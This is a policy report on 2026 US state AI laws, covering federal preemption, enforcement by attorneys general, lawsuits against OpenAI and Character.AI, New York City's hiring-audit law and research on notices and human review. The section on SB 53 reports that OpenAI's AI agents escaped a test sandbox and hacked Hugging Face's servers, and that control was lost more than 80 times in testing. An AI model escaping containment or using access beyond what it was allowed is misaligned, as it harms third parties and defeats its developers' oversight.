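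The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wants federal standards that keep protections such as child safety and transparency but exclude what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". This is more persuasive than banning state AI laws without replacing them, because the institute accepts that someone has to write the protections.

The argument about start-ups has some merit. A small company must work out whether its chatbot meets several different definitions of a companion, and then show reminders every hour in one state and every three hours in another. It can avoid some of this work by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then one state's legislature sets the rule for customers who cannot vote there. The argument applies less to frontier model laws, which are already very similar and exempt small companies from most duties.

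Advocates of state action reply that Congress has had years to pass a national standard and has not. Consumer and civil liberties groups told Levy's news agency that a ban on state laws would be a gift to AI companies that already faced little oversight. EPIC called the White House framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". States can also correct their mistakes relatively quickly, as Colorado did before its act applied to anyone, while a weak federal law that preempted stronger state laws might stay in place for decades.

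In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). That request is compatible with the earlier letter from 36 attorneys general opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, because Congress can set national rules without forbidding states to go further.

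The case for national rules is strongest for frontier models. A developer sells the same model in every state, a catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has more expertise in weapons and cyberattacks than the states do. The administration has restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national security grounds, as Brennen notes, so it no longer opposes all regulation of them. The case is much weaker for health insurance, professional licensing and rental housing. States already regulate these fields, and companies in them must follow different state rules whether or not they use AI.

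## Who enforces the new laws, and what do they cost and achieve?

Attorneys general enforce most of the 2026 AI laws, but they brought the year's biggest AI cases mainly under older consumer protection laws. The effects of most of the new laws can't be measured yet because many of their requirements start in 2027. The best available evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software that has been in force since 2023. Few employers visibly follow it, and the city has rarely enforced it.

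### Who can act

| Enforcer | Examples from 2026 | What limits enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions), Georgia SB 540 (chatbots), Maryland HB 895 (grocery prices), Illinois SB 315 (frontier models) | The office's staff and priorities |
| Attorney general and harmed people | Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification), Washington HB 2225 (chatbots), New Jersey's pricing act | A court order has put Minnesota's law on hold, and the other two start in 2027 |
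| Harmed people only | Oregon SB 1546 (chatbots) | Users must know about the violation and show an injury |
| Insurance regulator | Alabama SB 63 (coverage denials) | Fines only for repeat violations that form a general business pattern |
| Licensing board | Colorado HB 1195, for therapists who misuse AI | A board has more power over its licensees than over software companies |

Several states also give companies time to correct a violation before they face a penalty. Colorado usually allows 60 days and Maryland 45, while Georgia's attorney general may allow 30 for some less serious first violations. Maryland's law took effect on October 1, so no store could have faced a penalty under it before mid-November.

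These periods make sense while the rules are new and unclear. A warning letter can also fix a problem much faster than a lawsuit, and a small office can send many letters. But if a company can avoid any penalty by complying once the state notices, it has little reason to comply earlier. A correction may also come too late for the person harmed, such as a job applicant when the position has already gone to someone else. Colorado reduces this problem by denying the 60 days to companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly.

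The published budgets are small. Colorado, for example, set aside $46,190 for the first year of SB 189. The enforcing offices will therefore mostly have to rely on complaints.

### Why the biggest cases use older laws

On October 14, 2026, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests and allowing harm to minors. According to IAPP, the suits rest mainly on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states want local juries to hear them. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Two of the states, Idaho and Nebraska, passed chatbot laws in 2026 but could not sue under them because neither law applies until July 2027.

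Arizona is using an older law to bring a wide range of claims against OpenAI. Its suit alleges that the company made false statements about safety, hid design features that encourage dependence, offered unlicensed medical and legal advice, and failed to secure its model-testing environments. Other states have separate AI statutes on most of these subjects.

PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) had already described the same approach in July. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky sued Character Technologies partly under the state's data protection act, alleging that the company failed to check ages or obtain parents' consent (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against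 Character AI*).

General laws are harder to apply to some chatbot cases. To win a deception claim, a state has to show that the company's words or omissions were likely to mislead people. Under a law like Washington's, it could instead show that the chatbot never gave the required hourly notice.

A disclaimer can also complicate a case under an older law. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a psychiatrist. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that users who are told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. A bill that New York's Senate passed in May would prevent operators from escaping liability just by telling users that the chatbot is not human. Senators removed the bill's private right of action and left enforcement to the attorney general.

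### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

California's frontier model law, SB 53, was in force but did not require OpenAI to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which generally covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed.

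On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab faced the same challenge and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

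The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The caption does not rule out a role for SB 53, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute. But the state did not need SB 53 to sue.

A broader reporting duty would still have helped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If SB 53 had required reports of such incidents, the state might have learned about them earlier, without relying on subpoenas for the basic facts.

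In November, four nonprofits used the same unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risks of their most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than damages. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the older law also lets private groups sue. They must show that the practice they are challenging cost them money or property, which may be difficult when the main harm they fear has not happened.

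### What happened to New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on bias and relies on publicity to push employers toward fairer tools and on applicants to avoid the most biased ones.

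*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested whether applicants could find this information. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for notices and audits from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers could also decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. It covers a score only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties, and outsiders could not tell which had to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot determine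 how many employers violate the law or whether it has reduced discrimination.

A larger search produced similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants. Such software does not always include the kind of tool the law covers, so the difference does not measure violations.

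The audits also leave out data that could change their results. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, which just meets the federal rule of thumb for fair selection. Now suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected all of them. The women's true rate is then 40 out of 120, or 33 percent, which is two-thirds of the men's. Gerchick and colleagues found that most published results met the four-fifths rule, but that many of the tools could have failed it if the missing data were included. Employers with poor results may also have chosen not to publish them.

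### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of the law in its first two years by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

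None of those 17 possible violations has been proved, and one company may account for several. The comparison still reflects badly on the department because both teams had the same documents. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies it checked had published an audit, so it was reviewing employers that had at least tried to comply and missing any that had ignored the law.

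The department received very few complaints and did not investigate why. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Even a perfect hotline would have missed many violations, because applicants usually learn about the software from the employer's notice. An employer that sends no notice is therefore less likely to face a complaint. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but it does little to deter an employer that doesn't expect to be caught.

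The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints better, use more technical expertise and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look systematically for violations beyond complaints or to fully investigate the 17 violations that the Comptroller's staff identified. The department may therefore handle complaints better but still miss violations that nobody reports.

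In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had avoided AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on what those employers did instead, since a biased recruiter can be worse than the software.

Some of the 2026 laws avoid New York City's mistakes. Colorado's adopted rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer saw it, so an employer cannot escape SB 189 just by saying that other factors mattered more. Illinois will require frontier developers to send their audits to the state as well as publish them, so officials will not have to search company websites. But Colorado still depends heavily on rejected applicants to notice and report problems.

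### Do notices and human reviewers work?

Nobody can yet measure the effects of duties that start in 2027, but earlier experiments give some idea of what to expect from notices and human review, the two remedies legislators used most often.

A notice can change behavior a great deal. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls. When a chatbot disclosed at the start that it was not human, purchases fell by about 80 percent. The customers were assigned at random, so the disclosure very likely caused the drop. But they were hearing from a stranger and had little reason to stay on the line. A teenager who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months already knows that it is software, so an hourly reminder may change their behavior much less.

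The evidence on human review is more worrying. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90 percent of the time. Professional recruiters may be more careful, but they may also have less time for each application.

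Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent.

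Experience clearly helped, which supports Iowa's requirement that a physician who denies another physician's request be trained in the same or a similar specialty, but the results also show why expertise is not enough. A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer should be harder to mislead, but most of the new laws do not require reviewers to do this. Colorado's August draft came closest by barring automated decision-making technology from assisting with a review, though the reviewer may still know what the software originally decided.

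### Does one state's law change a product everywhere?

Companies sometimes change a product nationwide, but it is often hard to tell whether a state law was the reason. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 anywhere in the United States have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company told Route Fifty, in *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), that this went "much further than the law requires". It had made the change by January 2026, before any of that year's chatbot laws passed, so the families' lawsuits and the threat of more are a more likely cause. The chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025 may also have contributed.

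Minnesota's nudification ban had a narrower effect. xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, which shows that a company can limit a change to one state if it can tell where its users are. A state law is more likely to change a product nationwide when separate versions would be expensive, or when the company would be embarrassed to defend the one with weaker protections. Separate versions of a frontier model's safety testing would be expensive, for example, because a developer tests the same model wherever its customers live.

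### What different state rules cost

The technology industry mainly objects that every state writes its own rules. CCIA, the trade association for technology and communications companies, argues that inconsistent definitions and duties can raise compliance costs and make it harder to develop new products. Its announcement of its December survey, written by Jones, does not estimate those costs. Engine, which lobbies for startups, warns that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. It also argues that allowing private lawsuits, as Oregon does, invites bad-faith claims against small companies, which may find it cheaper to settle than to win in court.

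Companies that only use AI also face costs. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers and health care companies, points out that most state AI laws place duties on the businesses that use a tool as well as on its developer. A hospital or retailer therefore has to know what its software does and ensure that its contract requires the supplier to provide the necessary information. The firm tells clients to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks", though it sells advice on complying with them.

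That number is much too high for the laws passed before 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that supports protections for children online. Only 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI. Most of the others covered subjects such as deepfakes, education and government's own use of AI. The 2026 laws on chatbots, insurance and pricing will have raised both figures, so the industry's complaint is stronger now than at the start of the year.

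Reliable cost figures are scarce, and the best-known ones are forecasts. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency predicted that its rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $143 million in the first year, down from $834 million for an earlier draft that covered many more companies. Narrowing the rules therefore cut the expected cost by more than four-fifths, which suggests that a rule's scope can affect its cost at least as much as whether other states have copied it. Neither forecast includes the benefits to the people the rules protect.

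A company can avoid some of these costs by following the strictest rule everywhere, particularly where the statutes are similar, as the frontier model laws are. Other duties are harder to combine. For example, an operator may have to publish its crisis referrals in Oregon and report them to the Department of Law in Colorado. This paperwork costs a small company proportionally more, because much of the legal work is the same whether it has a thousand users or a million.

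States could cut much of this cost without weakening any protection by using the same definitions and report forms. The frontier model laws show that they can agree on definitions. For chatbots, a common definition would probably save startups more than a common reminder interval, because a company has to decide whether a law applies before it can comply with any part of it.
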